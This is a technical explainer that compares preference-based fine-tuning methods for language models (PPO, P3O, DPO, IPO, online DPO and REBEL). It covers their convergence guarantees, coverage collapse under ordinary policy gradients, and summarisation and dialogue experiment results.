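### P3O compared with PPO

Wu and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and models with 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for P3O, which should have favoured PPO. They also doubled PPO's batch of prompts so that both methods used the same number of completions. Every 500 steps they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from π_0.

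On summaries, P3O with joint clipping reached almost the same top reward as the other methods with less divergence. Separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward but had a worse trade-off between reward and divergence. On dialogues, P3O achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence for both model sizes, and the researchers reported an overall gain in reward of 0.1 to 0.3.

They then compared the dialogue checkpoints with the highest rewards. P3O scored −0.302 at a divergence of 9.83, PPO −0.613 at 7.02, and the starting model −1.195. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons and to the starting model's in 69.3%. P3O had also moved further from π_0 than PPO, so the evidence for a better trade-off between reward and divergence comes from the curves, not from these checkpoints alone. Length probably does not explain P3O's win rate over PPO, because its answers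 were shorter, averaging 80 tokens to PPO's 109, and Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, with a simple prompt, favours longer summaries than people do.

Removing the clip worsened the trade-off between reward and divergence, especially early in training and at higher learning rates, though it slightly raised the final reward. P3O's reward already includes a KL penalty, so the worse trade-off is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that such a penalty makes clipping unnecessary.

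### DPO: training a policy as if it were a reward model

P3O still needs a reward model. DPO does without one by applying the pair equation to people's choices, with the starting model π_0 as the reference policy. For a policy π_θ in training, define the margin between two completions as

m(y,y') = (1/η) × [ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x)) − ln(π_θ(y'|x)/π_0(y'|x))].

By the pair equation, the exact solution has a margin equal to the reward gap for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers y to y' at σ(reward gap), which for the exact solution is therefore σ(m(y,y')). Rafailov and colleagues train the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

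−ln σ(m(preferred, rejected)).

The DPO loss is the loss for training a reward model, with the policy's margin in place of the reward gap. A single round of supervised training therefore replaces both reward-model training and the reinforcement learning that would follow it.

The policy can replace the reward model because its log-ratios, multiplied by 1/η, equal the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the three-completion example, each log-ratio after the exact step is the reward minus 1.143. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function is equivalent to one of this form. DPO is therefore also invariant in Wu and colleagues' sense.

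In the original DPO recipe, the trainer draws two completions per prompt from π_0, asks people which is better, and fits the policy to their answers. Most trainers would rather use a public dataset, whose completions may come from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred completions and use it as π_0, so that the data are more typical of π_0. Training requires no new completions, which saves compute but makes the result depend on what the dataset covers. Rafailov and colleagues reported results as good as PPO's or better with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

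One step of gradient descent on a pair moves the parameters in the direction

(1/η) σ(−m) × (∇ln π_θ(preferred|x) − ∇ln π_θ(rejected|x)).

The bracket has the same form as in RLOO and P3O, but the weight in front contains no reward and depends instead on how well the policy already ranks the pair. At the start, the margin m is 0 and the weight σ(−m) is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at m = 2, when the policy ranks the pair correctly, and rises to 0.88 at m = −2, when it ranks the pair incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate when they left this weight out.

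### What the labels determine

DPO never sees the reward gap directly, so it can recover the gap only from how often each completion wins. Suppose y wins against y' with probability p. The expected loss for this pair is

−p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln σ(−m).

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − p, which is negative when m is small and positive when m is large, so the loss has one minimum, where σ(m) = p. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, p is σ(reward gap), and the best margin is the reward gap itself. For rewards of 2 and 1, the better completion wins 73% of the time and the best margin is 1; for rewards of 2 and 0, the figures are 88% and 2. These are the rewards of completions C, A and B from the earlier example, and the margins match those from the exact step.

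Suppose the completion with the higher reward is always labelled as preferred. Then p = 1 for both pairs, so DPO uses the same loss for each, ln(1 + e^(−m)), even though one reward gap is twice the other. This loss is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that this undermines the KL penalty. If one completion always wins, the optimal policy gives the other zero probability for any value of η. A smaller step size slows training but does not change the policy it leads to. Small samples can create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a dataset with one label per pair cannot record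 any disagreement.

In principle, a separate reward model has the same problem, because it would need an infinite reward gap to fit such labels. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage method share an optimum whenever the best-fitting reward is finite, even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. They argue that in practice regularisation keeps the reward model from fitting the labels fully, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty in the second stage still constrains the policy. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model, though early stopping can restore some of it. A large network also shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs may limit its margins.

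### IPO: a fixed target margin

Azar and colleagues' own remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes the objective. They start from a general problem, which is to maximise

E[ Ψ(P(y preferred to y')) ] − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π_0),

where y comes from the policy π, y' comes from the distribution μ that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as DPO's. This function has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.996 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.73.

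IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its probability of winning against completions from μ. No completion's reward can exceed 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. The solution follows from the exact step, with the probability of beating a completion from μ as the reward. IPO needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes, because it never converts preferences into scores.

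To train on recorded choices, let h be the log-ratio of the preferred completion minus that of the rejected one, so that h = ηm. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. In the order where the first completion won, the target for h is η, and in the reverse order it is 0. Adding the two terms gives

(h − η)² + h² = 2(h − η/2)² + a constant.

IPO therefore minimises the average of (h − η/2)². This gives DPO's margin the same target, ½, for every pair. If the margin exceeds ½, the gradient pushes it back down, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

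The target doesn't depend on the reward gap, but disagreement between labels still changes the best margin. If y wins with probability p, then on average a fraction p of the terms pull the margin towards ½ and the rest pull it towards −½, so the best margin for an isolated pair is p − ½. The table compares the best margins for the two pairs used above.

| Rewards | DPO, labels at Bradley-Terry probabilities | DPO, higher reward always wins | IPO, labels at Bradley-Terry probabilities | IPO, higher reward always wins |
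|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | No finite value | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | No finite value | 0.38 | 0.5 |

IPO gives stable targets but no longer reproduces the reward gap. If two completions start out equally likely and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred completion a probability of σ(η/2), which is 0.51 at η = 0.1, 0.62 at η = 1 and 0.99 at η = 10. DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of η.

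Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference by training a policy over three possible completions. Each pair was compared once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had converged on the top completion at every penalty weight, while IPO stayed closer to π_0 when the penalty was strong. Their tests used at most four completions and no language model, so they support the mathematics but don't show how often DPO has this problem in ordinary fine-tuning.

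Neither loss controls the probability of each completion separately. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that DPO and IPO both restrain the ratio between two completions' probabilities, but not how far either probability moves from its value under the reference policy. If both probabilities fall to a tenth of their old values, the ratio is unchanged. The lost probability must go to other completions, which may not appear in the data at all. Azar and colleagues give an example with three completions, where the data contain only the first two. Infinitely many policies minimise IPO's loss in this case, because it fixes the ratio between the first two and does not constrain the third. Their proof that the minimum is unique requires the data distribution to cover exactly the completions that π_0 can produce, and restricts the policy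 to the same set.

### Iterative DPO: fresh pairs and new labels

As the policy changes during training, DPO's training data become less typical of the completions it produces. Iterative DPO, which Gao and colleagues credit to a 2024 paper by Guo and colleagues, refreshes the data in each round. The trainer draws two new completions per prompt from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, converts the difference in reward into a label, and trains with the DPO loss. Iterative DPO therefore needs the sampling and the reward model that DPO had removed, but it still needs no critic.

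Wu and colleagues had described a version of this method in 2023 under the name online DPO. They keep π_0 as the reference policy and label y the winner at random, with probability σ(G), where G is the reward gap r(x,y) − r(x,y'). Since the trainer knows this probability, the random draw is unnecessary. They also give a less noisy loss that averages over both possible labels:

−σ(G) ln σ(m) − σ(−G) ln σ(−m).

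The loss is smallest at m = G, so the method has the same target policy as the pair equation. If the trainer instead always labels the higher-reward completion the winner, the loss has no finite minimum even with fresh samples, just as with a fixed dataset. The learning rate and the number of steps then have to limit how far the policy moves.

Even with the averaged loss, online DPO approaches its target differently from P3O. DPO weights each pair's update by (σ(G) − σ(m))/η. At the start, with η = 1, gaps of 1, 2 and 10 give weights of 0.23, 0.38 and 0.50. P3O's weights are half the gap (0.5, 1 and 5), ignoring its KL penalty and clipping. Large gaps therefore have relatively little influence on DPO's first steps, although the final margins should reflect them in full.

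In Wu and colleagues' experiments, online DPO learned faster than P3O on summaries, but its divergence from π_0 was 25% higher at the same reward. On dialogues, the two methods' best checkpoints had almost the same reward (−0.298 for online DPO and −0.302 for P3O), but online DPO's divergence was higher (12.01 compared with 9.83). GPT-4 preferred online DPO's answers to P3O's in 45.4% of comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves the policy towards a distant target and may take a poor route to it, while a policy gradient aims to increase the reward at every step. They did not test this explanation, and they did not tune the learning rate for either method.

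### What each method keeps

The methods differ in whether they use the size of the reward gap, whether they train on fresh samples, and whether they need a reward model.

| Method | Reward model | Completions | Use of the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | Needed | Fresh pairs | Scales each update but sets no target margin |
| DPO | Not needed | Fixed dataset | Enters only through how often each completion wins |
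| IPO | Not needed | Fixed dataset | Same as DPO, but with a target of ½ for each recorded choice |
| Iterative DPO, labels at Bradley-Terry probabilities | Needed | Fresh pairs | Sets the target margin |
| Iterative DPO, higher reward always wins | Needed | Fresh pairs | Only its sign counts |

Discarding the size of the gap makes sense when people supply the labels, because a choice between two completions does not reveal it. A reward model does provide the gap, and reducing it to a single win or loss discards most of that information. Distinguishing a 73% chance of winning from an 88% chance takes roughly 30 random labels for the same pair, whereas the two rewards give the gap directly.

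## When REBEL converges, and how fast

If REBEL could fit every reward gap perfectly, each iteration would be an exact mirror descent step. A real network fits the gaps only approximately, and from a limited sample. For this case, Gao and colleagues prove a bound on how far REBEL can fall short of another policy. The bound depends on the fitting error and on how well the training data cover the completions that the other policy would produce.

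### The guarantee and its constants

REBEL runs for T iterations. In iteration t it draws pairs of completions, with y from the current policy π_t and y' from the base distribution μ, and fits differences in log-ratio to reward gaps by least squares. The next policy, π_{t+1}, is the π_θ that minimises the average of

[ (1/η) ( ln(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − ln(π_θ(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x)) ) − (r(x,y) − r(x,y')) ]².

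Let J(π) be a policy's expected reward, averaged over prompts, and let π* be any policy that the trainer would like to match, such as the best possible one. Theorem 1 states that

(1/T) Σ_t [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ] ≤ 2A √(ln|Y| / T) + √(10 C ε).

|Y| is the number of possible completions. ε is an upper limit on the mean squared error of the fit in every iteration, measured on new pairs from the same distributions. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and completions. If π* gives a completion a probability of 0.5 and μ gives it 0.01, C is at least 50.

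A is an upper limit on the absolute value of the fitted advantage across all prompts, completions and iterations. The fitted advantage is f_t(x,y) = (1/η) ln(π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)), the reward that the network has in effect fitted, minus its average over completions sampled from π_t for the same prompt. If the fit is perfect, the fitted advantage equals the ordinary advantage, so A can be 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

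Only the first term shrinks as training goes on. With C = 6 and ε = 0.001, the second term is 0.24 however many iterations the trainer runs. The bound applies to the average over all T policies. At least one of them must do as well as the average, but it may not be the last one.

### How the proof works

Let e_t(x,y) = f_t(x,y) − r(x,y) be the error of the fitted reward. REBEL's loss depends only on e_t(x,y) − e_t(x,y'), so any offset shared by all completions to a prompt cancels. Since y and y' are drawn independently, the mean square of this difference is the sum of three terms: the variance of e_t under π_t, its variance under μ, and the squared difference between its means under π_t and μ. All three are nonnegative and sum to at most ε, so each is at most ε.

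The next part of the proof treats the fitted policy as an exact mirror descent step for the reward f_t, which it is by definition. If η is at most 1/A, one such step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≥ η × (average fitted advantage under π*) − η²A².

Summing these inequalities over T iterations cancels all the divergences on the left except the first and last, which leaves at most KL(π* ‖ π_0). If π_0 is uniform over all completions, KL(π* ‖ π_0) is at most ln|Y|. The fitted advantage under π*, averaged over iterations, is therefore at most ln|Y|/(ηT) + ηA². Setting η = √(ln|Y|/T)/A makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of 2A√(ln|Y|/T).

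The last part of the proof replaces fitted advantages with true ones. J(π*) − J(π_t) is the average true advantage under π*, but the regression controls the error only on completions from π_t and μ. Gao and colleagues show that the mean squared difference between true and fitted advantages is at most 10ε on completions from μ. No completion is more than C times as likely under π* as under μ, so the mean squared difference under π* is at most 10Cε. The average difference is therefore at most √(10Cε), the second term of the bound.

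The factor of 10 is unnecessary. The fitted advantage minus the true one is e_t minus its average under π_t. On completions from μ, the mean square of this difference is the sum of two of the three parts above, the variance under μ and the squared difference between the averages, and this sum is at most ε. The second term can therefore be √(Cε), which reduces it from 0.24 to 0.08 in the example.

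### Why one completion must come from the current policy

An advantage compares a completion with the average reward of π_t, so the proof requires the error to be measured on π_t's own completions. Suppose, in the three-completion example, that both members of every pair come from a dataset containing only A and C. The dataset would cover the best completion, and a network could fit the gap between A and C with zero measured error. But the network could still make the policy far worse by raising the probability of B, the worst completion, from 30% to 99%. When y comes from π_t, 30% of the first completions are B, so this mistake makes the loss large.

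Another distribution can replace π_t if it covers everything π_t produces, but the bound then includes an additional concentrability coefficient. Q-NPG, an earlier sample-based form of the natural policy gradient, draws actions uniformly at random to cover both π_t and π*. Gao and colleagues note that its sample requirement therefore grows polynomially with |Y|, which is unworkable for text. REBEL avoids this because a trainer can return to the same prompt and draw one completion from each distribution.

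### Why exact steps converge faster

Exact steps have a 1/T rate. T exact steps of size η from π_0 amount to a single step of size ηT, which maximises J(π) − KL(π ‖ π_0)/(ηT). The result must score at least as well on this objective as π* does, so

J(π*) − J(π_T) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_0)/(ηT).

For the same three completions, with η = 1, the best policy always answers C and the divergence is ln 5, or 1.61. The bound is 0.80 after two steps and 0.16 after ten, while the actual gaps are 0.29 and about 0.0001. The bound applies to the last policy, because exact steps never lower the expected reward.

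Fitted steps lose this rate because of the term η²A². For an exact step, the corresponding term is at most η times the reward that the step gains. These gains add up to no more than the range of the reward, so the sum of the terms stays bounded as T grows. A fitted step gains fitted reward, which may be partly error, and the errors can differ between iterations. The bound therefore includes the full η²A² at every iteration, and η has to shrink as T grows to limit the sum. The resulting rate is 1/√T, so halving the first term takes four times as many iterations.

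### Testing the assumptions

No one starts training from a uniform policy, which would produce random strings of tokens. Assuming one also makes the bound very weak. Gao and colleagues' summarisation experiments limited completions to 53 tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, ln|Y| is about 573. With A = 1, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 229,000 iterations. The experiments made one pass over about 117,000 prompts in batches of 512, or about 230 iterations. The first term would then be 3.2, which is useless when advantages are at most 1.

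The proof uses the uniformity of π_0 only to replace KL(π* ‖ π_0) with ln|Y|, so the bound also holds for other starting policies if the divergence is left in place. Suppose the starting model gives an optimal completion one time in six on every prompt, and let π* be the same model restricted to its optimal completions. The divergence is then ln 6, or 1.79, and about 720 iterations suffice. After 230 iterations, the first term would be 0.18. A pretrained start can also make the bound worse, because the divergence exceeds ln|Y| if π_0 gives the target completions less probability than a uniform policy would.

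The constant A is harder to control because it limits both the reward and the fitted log-ratio of every possible completion, including unsampled ones. Both calculations above, with 229,000 and 720 iterations, use η = 0.05, so with A = 1 no completion's log-ratio may differ from the average by more than 0.05 in any iteration. Over 53 tokens, that allows an average difference of less than 0.001 per token. A small ε does not ensure this, because it limits the average squared error and not the largest one.

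C can grow with length, because token ratios multiply. If π* gives each token of some completion 10% more probability than μ does, C is at least 156 at 53 tokens and about 10⁴¹ at 1,000. But if π* is the starting model restricted to its optimal completions, and μ = π_0, C is 6 whatever the length. This favours tasks where many completions earn full reward, such as mathematics problems that accept any solution with the right answer.

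Gao and colleagues defend assuming a small ε by pointing out that large networks are flexible enough to fit reward gaps. They also give a case where ε must shrink as the number of pairs grows. If log-probabilities (apart from the normaliser) and rewards are both linear in the same d features, REBEL's loss is an ordinary linear regression, and its error is typically proportional to d divided by the number of pairs. For a transformer, a small ε remains an assumption, and the theorem does not cover how many gradient steps are needed to reach it.

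One more assumption does not match how Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments. They drew both completions from π_t, so μ = π_t and C is the largest value of π*/π_t. C must then stay small in every iteration even though training keeps changing π_t, and Theorem 1 does not show that it will.

### What earlier theory says about NPG

Gao and colleagues take the concentrability coefficient from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. Its method, conservative policy iteration, relates the gain in reward to how far each new policy moves from the last. Gao and colleagues also build on a 2021 analysis of NPG by Agarwal and colleagues. For a table of logits with exact gradients, where NPG is the exact step, Agarwal and colleagues proved a 1/T rate that does not depend on the number of possible actions. This is possible because, in the bound for exact steps, KL(π* ‖ π_0) is at most ln|Y| from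 a uniform start, and a step size of ln|Y| cancels it. When the steps contain errors from learning, the rate Agarwal and colleagues proved also drops to 1/√T.

According to Gao and colleagues, Theorem 1 matches the strongest guarantees of its type, in which the learned policy competes with any policy that the data cover. REBEL achieves this without a Fisher matrix.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantees in this literature do not show how much a good pretrained model helps. Some require a uniform start. Others depend on the smallest probability that the policy gives an optimal action at any time during training, which nobody knows in advance. Mei and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the ordinary policy gradient can stay near a poor policy for longer when the best action is less likely at the start. This left open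 the possibility that a good starting model is enough to avoid the slowdown.

### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a starting model by its response coverage. For each prompt x, let Y*_x be the set of completions with the highest possible reward. Then

Cov(π) = average over prompts of 1/π(Y*_x|x).

This is the average number of draws needed to produce an optimal completion, so smaller is better. A model that succeeds half the time on one prompt and a tenth of the time on another has a coverage of (2 + 10)/2 = 6. Concentrability depends instead on the worst prompt and completion, so C would be 10 on these two prompts for the starting model restricted to its optimal completions.

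A good starting model can produce optimal completions without any training through best-of-N sampling, which draws N completions and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that none of the N completions is optimal is at most Cov(π)/N. If each draw has a one-in-six chance of being optimal, 20 draws include an optimal completion 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues want comparable results from training, and they call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows only polynomially with the starting model's coverage, the complexity of the set of policies and the accuracy required.

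The measure suits rewards that mark each completion as right or wrong. A learned reward model may give almost every completion a different score. Each prompt then has only one optimal completion, and even a good language model has an enormous coverage value. A few very hard prompts can also dominate the average. If a model succeeds once in a million draws on 1% of prompts, those prompts alone add 10,000 to the average. Huang and colleagues partly address this with a version of their main theorem that compares the learned policy with any chosen policy, not only the best one.

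### How the ordinary gradient loses coverage

Their first result is that REINFORCE is not coverage-preserving. Let s be the largest acceptable gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible. For any s up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards between −1 and 1, and a starting model with a coverage of at most 6. Before the policy settles within s of the best reward, its coverage must rise to exp(c/√s), where c stays between two positive constants. Neither sampling noise nor shared parameters can cause this rise, because the gradients are exact and the policy is a table of logits. The number of steps is at least proportional to exp(c/√s). If c were 1, this expression would be about 22,000 at s = 0.01 and 10⁴³ at s = 0.0001.

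Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. It can happen while the reward keeps rising, as a small example shows. Suppose one completion is best, another is nearly as good, and 100 poor ones equally share the remaining third of the probability. The table compares one ordinary gradient step of size 1 with one exact step at η = 1.

| Completion | Reward | Before | After ordinary step | After exact step |
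|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.225 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.610 |
| 100 poor ones together | 0 | 0.333 | 0.306 | 0.165 |

The ordinary step raises expected reward from 0.62 to 0.64 but lowers the best completion's probability. It changes each logit by probability times advantage, which gives +0.142 for the good completion, +0.064 for the best one and −0.002 for each poor one. The good completion therefore gains probability and all the others lose it. After roughly 2,000 steps, the best completion's probability has fallen to about 0.004 and expected reward has levelled off near 0.9. The best completion recovers slowly because its updates are proportional to its own probability. Exact steps avoid this slowdown, and 33 of them raise its probability to 0.90.

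The theorem also holds with a KL penalty towards π_0 of any strength. The penalty has to be weak, though, because a strong one keeps the optimum too close to π_0 to be within s of the best reward. In the example, the penalised optimum gives the best completion a probability of 0.90 only if η is about 33 or more. At η = 33, the penalty adds 0.1 to the best completion's effective reward only after its probability has fallen by a factor of 27, so most of the coverage is lost before the penalty has a noticeable effect.

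Huang and colleagues expect collapse in more complicated settings too, because it occurs even in their simple problem. Their theorem proves that collapse can happen, but not that it is common. They mention two successful recipes for training reasoning models, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that use clipped policy gradients with no KL penalty.

### Why resetting the reference policy helps

The remedy is to strongly penalise moving away from the latest iterate π_t, which REBEL uses as its reference policy. Each target then stays close to π_t, where the optimisation is well behaved, and the small improvements add up. A constant η is enough when the reference is reset to the latest iterate at each step, whereas a fixed reference requires η to grow in proportion to 1/s.

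With exact steps, the shortfall after T iterations is at most ln Cov(π_0)/(ηT), and the probability of an optimal completion never falls. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate steps keep almost the same rate. If the KL divergence from each new policy to its exact target is at most

1 / (64 Cov(π_0) T² ln(eT)),

the final policy's shortfall is at most ln(2 Cov(π_0))/(ηT). The 1/√T in Theorem 1 is therefore not an unavoidable price of fitting, provided that the fit is accurate enough. The tolerance shrinks slightly faster than 1/T² because errors in early steps carry through all the later ones.

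Under the same condition, every iterate gives optimal completions at least half the probability that π_0 gave them, for most prompts. The guaranteed share of prompts grows slowly with T, from 82% at T = 1,000 to 87% at T = 1,000,000.

The result applies to any method that approximates the exact step, including variants of PPO. One variant drops the clip, penalises change from π_t and resets the reference after each batch. For the class of policies discussed below, the number of gradient steps it needs grows roughly as 1/s³, even on the problem where REINFORCE needs exponentially many. Huang and colleagues also analyse a clipped variant and find that the clip helps statistically, by stopping a few completions with large probability ratios from dominating a batch, but does not replace the penalty. Their clipping range for whole completions runs from 0.14 to 7.4, far wider than PPO's usual 0.8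 to 1.2 for tokens. It is still not known whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.

Experiments support resets, though they do not isolate coverage as the reason. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained language models on mathematics with a method that compares KL-adjusted rewards among completions to the same prompt. Averaged over five benchmarks, the method scored 46.58 with periodic resets and 32.96 with a fixed reference. But resets also weaken the overall penalty, so the fixed-reference run may have done worse simply because its penalty kept the model closer to where it started. Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments are better evidence on this point because they included weaker fixed penalties.

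Huang and colleagues suggest that the comparison also counts against pairwise methods that keep π_0 as the reference, such as online DPO. They argue that a squared-loss version of online DPO is prone to collapse because it has the same solution as the fixed-penalty problem. This is plausible but unproved, because collapse depends on the path training takes, and two losses with the same solution can reach it by different paths.

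### The guarantee for on-policy REBEL

The 2026 analysis also fills the gap that Theorem 1 leaves when both completions come from π_t. Huang and colleagues study this version with explicit sample and step counts. They assume a softmax-linear policy,

π_θ(y|x) proportional to exp(φ(x,y)·θ),

where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of d features for the whole completion and θ holds the adjustable weights. The reward must be linear in the same features, so r(x,y) = φ(x,y)·θ* for some θ*.

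Under these assumptions, the policy's normaliser cancels within each pair, and REBEL's regression loss is a quadratic function of θ, so every local minimum is global. The weights θ_t + ηθ* give the exact step and fit any pair the trainer draws with zero error. Differences in log-ratio are exactly linear in θ here, so a single Gauss-Newton step minimises the loss. An iteration that minimises the loss over the full distribution is therefore both an exact mirror descent step and an NPG step.

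The rest of the proof connects one iteration to the next. When both completions come from π_t, REBEL's loss equals twice the mean squared error of the fitted advantages. Gradient descent makes this error small on the batch, and a concentration inequality shows that it is also small on new samples. The small error then keeps the coverage of the next policy close to that of π_0 on most prompts, which Theorem 1 assumes without proof, so the next batch is still informative.

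Let D be an upper limit on the reward gap between two completions to the same prompt, calculated from the features and θ*. The guarantee sets

η = ln(2 Cov(π_0))/D and T = D/s, rounded up.

With a probability that the trainer can choose in advance, the final policy is within s of the best possible reward. Both the total number of gradient steps and the total number of completions grow as

Cov(π_0) D³/s³,

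apart from logarithmic factors. The number of completions depends on the number of features only through a logarithm, whereas for the PPO variant without clipping it grows in proportion to that number. Huang and colleagues' bound for the regression used to train the Kimi models, which subtracts an average reward in place of pairing completions, grows slightly faster, as 1/s^3.5.

Polynomial growth can still mean large numbers. With Cov(π_0) = 6, D = 1 and s = 0.1, the formulas give η = 2.5 and only ten iterations, but each iteration must bring the mean squared error below 0.000007. That takes about 294,000 gradient steps per iteration, or 2.9 million in total. With 1,000 features and a 5% chance of failure, training uses about 350 million completions. Halving s multiplies the gradient steps by nearly ten. These worst-case figures suffice for every problem of this form, so they are a poor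 guide to how much data an ordinary run needs.

The two guarantees make different trade-offs between generality and completeness:

| | Theorem 1 | On-policy REBEL |
|---|---|---|
| Second completion | From μ | From π_t |
| Policies allowed | Any | Softmax-linear |
| Accuracy of the fit | Assumed | Proved from the number of samples and steps |
| Coverage | Assumed for μ | Needed only for π_0 |
| Policy that meets the bound | At least one of the T policies | The last one |

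### What the softmax-linear assumption leaves out

Huang and colleagues describe softmax-linear policies as a simplified model of fine-tuning, in which training changes only the weights on the features learned in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features, so the loss is no longer quadratic.

A language model would not satisfy the assumption even if only its last layer were trained. A softmax-linear policy has one normaliser for all completions to a prompt, which cancels within a pair. A language model has a separate normaliser at every token, which depends on the text so far. Two completions share these normalisers only up to the token where they diverge. The later normalisers don't cancel, which makes the loss nonlinear in θ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each completion as a single unit and that probability ratios over whole completions can be large.

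Under their analysis, each iteration should also come close to its target before the reference policy changes. Few trainers follow this practice, and common recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch. In their summarisation runs, Gao and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 prompts. We cannot tell from the theory whether that is enough for a transformer, because its step counts apply only to the quadratic loss.

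## REBEL compared with PPO and DPO on summaries and chat

The theory does not settle how well REBEL works on transformers, so the case for using it depends on experiments. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on two chat models. REBEL did about as well as PPO or slightly better, and it beat DPO by a wide margin on summaries and a narrow margin on chat. In most later tests, it matched PPO on mathematics and either matched or did worse than DPO on chat.

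### The summarisation study

The TL;DR dataset contains about 117,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, and about 93,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Each started from a version fine-tuned to imitate the human summaries, and each had a reward model of the same size.

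REBEL drew both completions from the current policy π_t and used η = 1. The reward also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_0, with the same weight of 0.05 as in PPO and iterative DPO. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human ones on 600 test posts. The table gives the percentage of posts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary, followed by the reward model's average score and the KL divergence from π_0 at the two smaller sizes.

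| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | Win rate, 6.9B | Reward and KL, 1.4B | Reward and KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 | −0.51, 0 | −0.38, 0 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 | 0.10, 29.6 | 2.40, 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – | 1.73, 29.7 | 2.37, 28.1 |
| REINFORCE | – | – | 70.7 | – | – |
| RLOO, 2 completions | – | – | 74.2 | – | – |
| RLOO, 4 completions | – | – | 77.9 | – | – |
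| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 | 1.74, 29.3 | 2.37, 27.2 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 | 1.84, 32.6 | 2.44, 29.0 |

### How far REBEL was ahead of PPO

At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL leads PPO by 0.5 points and RLOO with four completions by 0.2, but the sampling error on 600 judgements is about 1.7 points, so these leads are too small to show that REBEL is better. Gao and colleagues did not run PPO, RLOO or REINFORCE at this size. They copied PPO's figure from a 2024 paper on PPO's implementation details, and the RLOO and REINFORCE figures from a 2024 paper by Ahmadian and colleagues. Small differences in training or judging could easily change the scores by more than half a point.

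The results at the smaller sizes come from the paper's own training runs, three per method, in which REBEL led PPO by 3.4 and 2.8 points. These gaps are 3.0 and 2.6 times their standard errors, estimated from the variation between runs. With three runs per method, a t-test requires a ratio of about 2.8 for significance at the 5% level, so the evidence for a real difference is moderate.

REBEL also moved further from π_0 than PPO. Subtracting the training penalty (0.05 times the divergence) from the reward gives 0.21 for REBEL and 0.28 for PPO at 1.4 billion parameters, and 0.99 and 1.01 at 2.8 billion. The two methods therefore perform about equally on the objective they both optimise, and REBEL's advantage lies in GPT-4's judgements. In the learning curves for the 2.8-billion-parameter models, REBEL reached higher rewards at higher divergences during training, but the two methods ended with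 similar values of both.

### Why DPO did worse

DPO trailed REBEL by 12.4, 16.5 and 9.7 points at the three sizes. However, DPO trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, while REBEL sampled new summaries and scored them with a reward model. The two methods therefore differed in their training data as well as their loss.

Iterative DPO helps to separate these effects. Gao and colleagues' version used the same reward model as REBEL, took π_t as the reference policy, and always labelled the higher-scoring summary as the winner. It scored 4.5 points higher than DPO at 1.4 billion parameters and 9.4 points higher at 2.8 billion. REBEL beat iterative DPO by a further 7.9 and 7.1 points, respectively.

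The second gain is the study's best evidence that the size of the reward gap helps. However, iterative DPO uses win-or-lose labels, so its loss has no finite minimum. Labels set to Bradley-Terry probabilities would give it one, but Gao and colleagues did not test them. Some of REBEL's gain may therefore come from having a finite target rather than from using the size of the reward gap.

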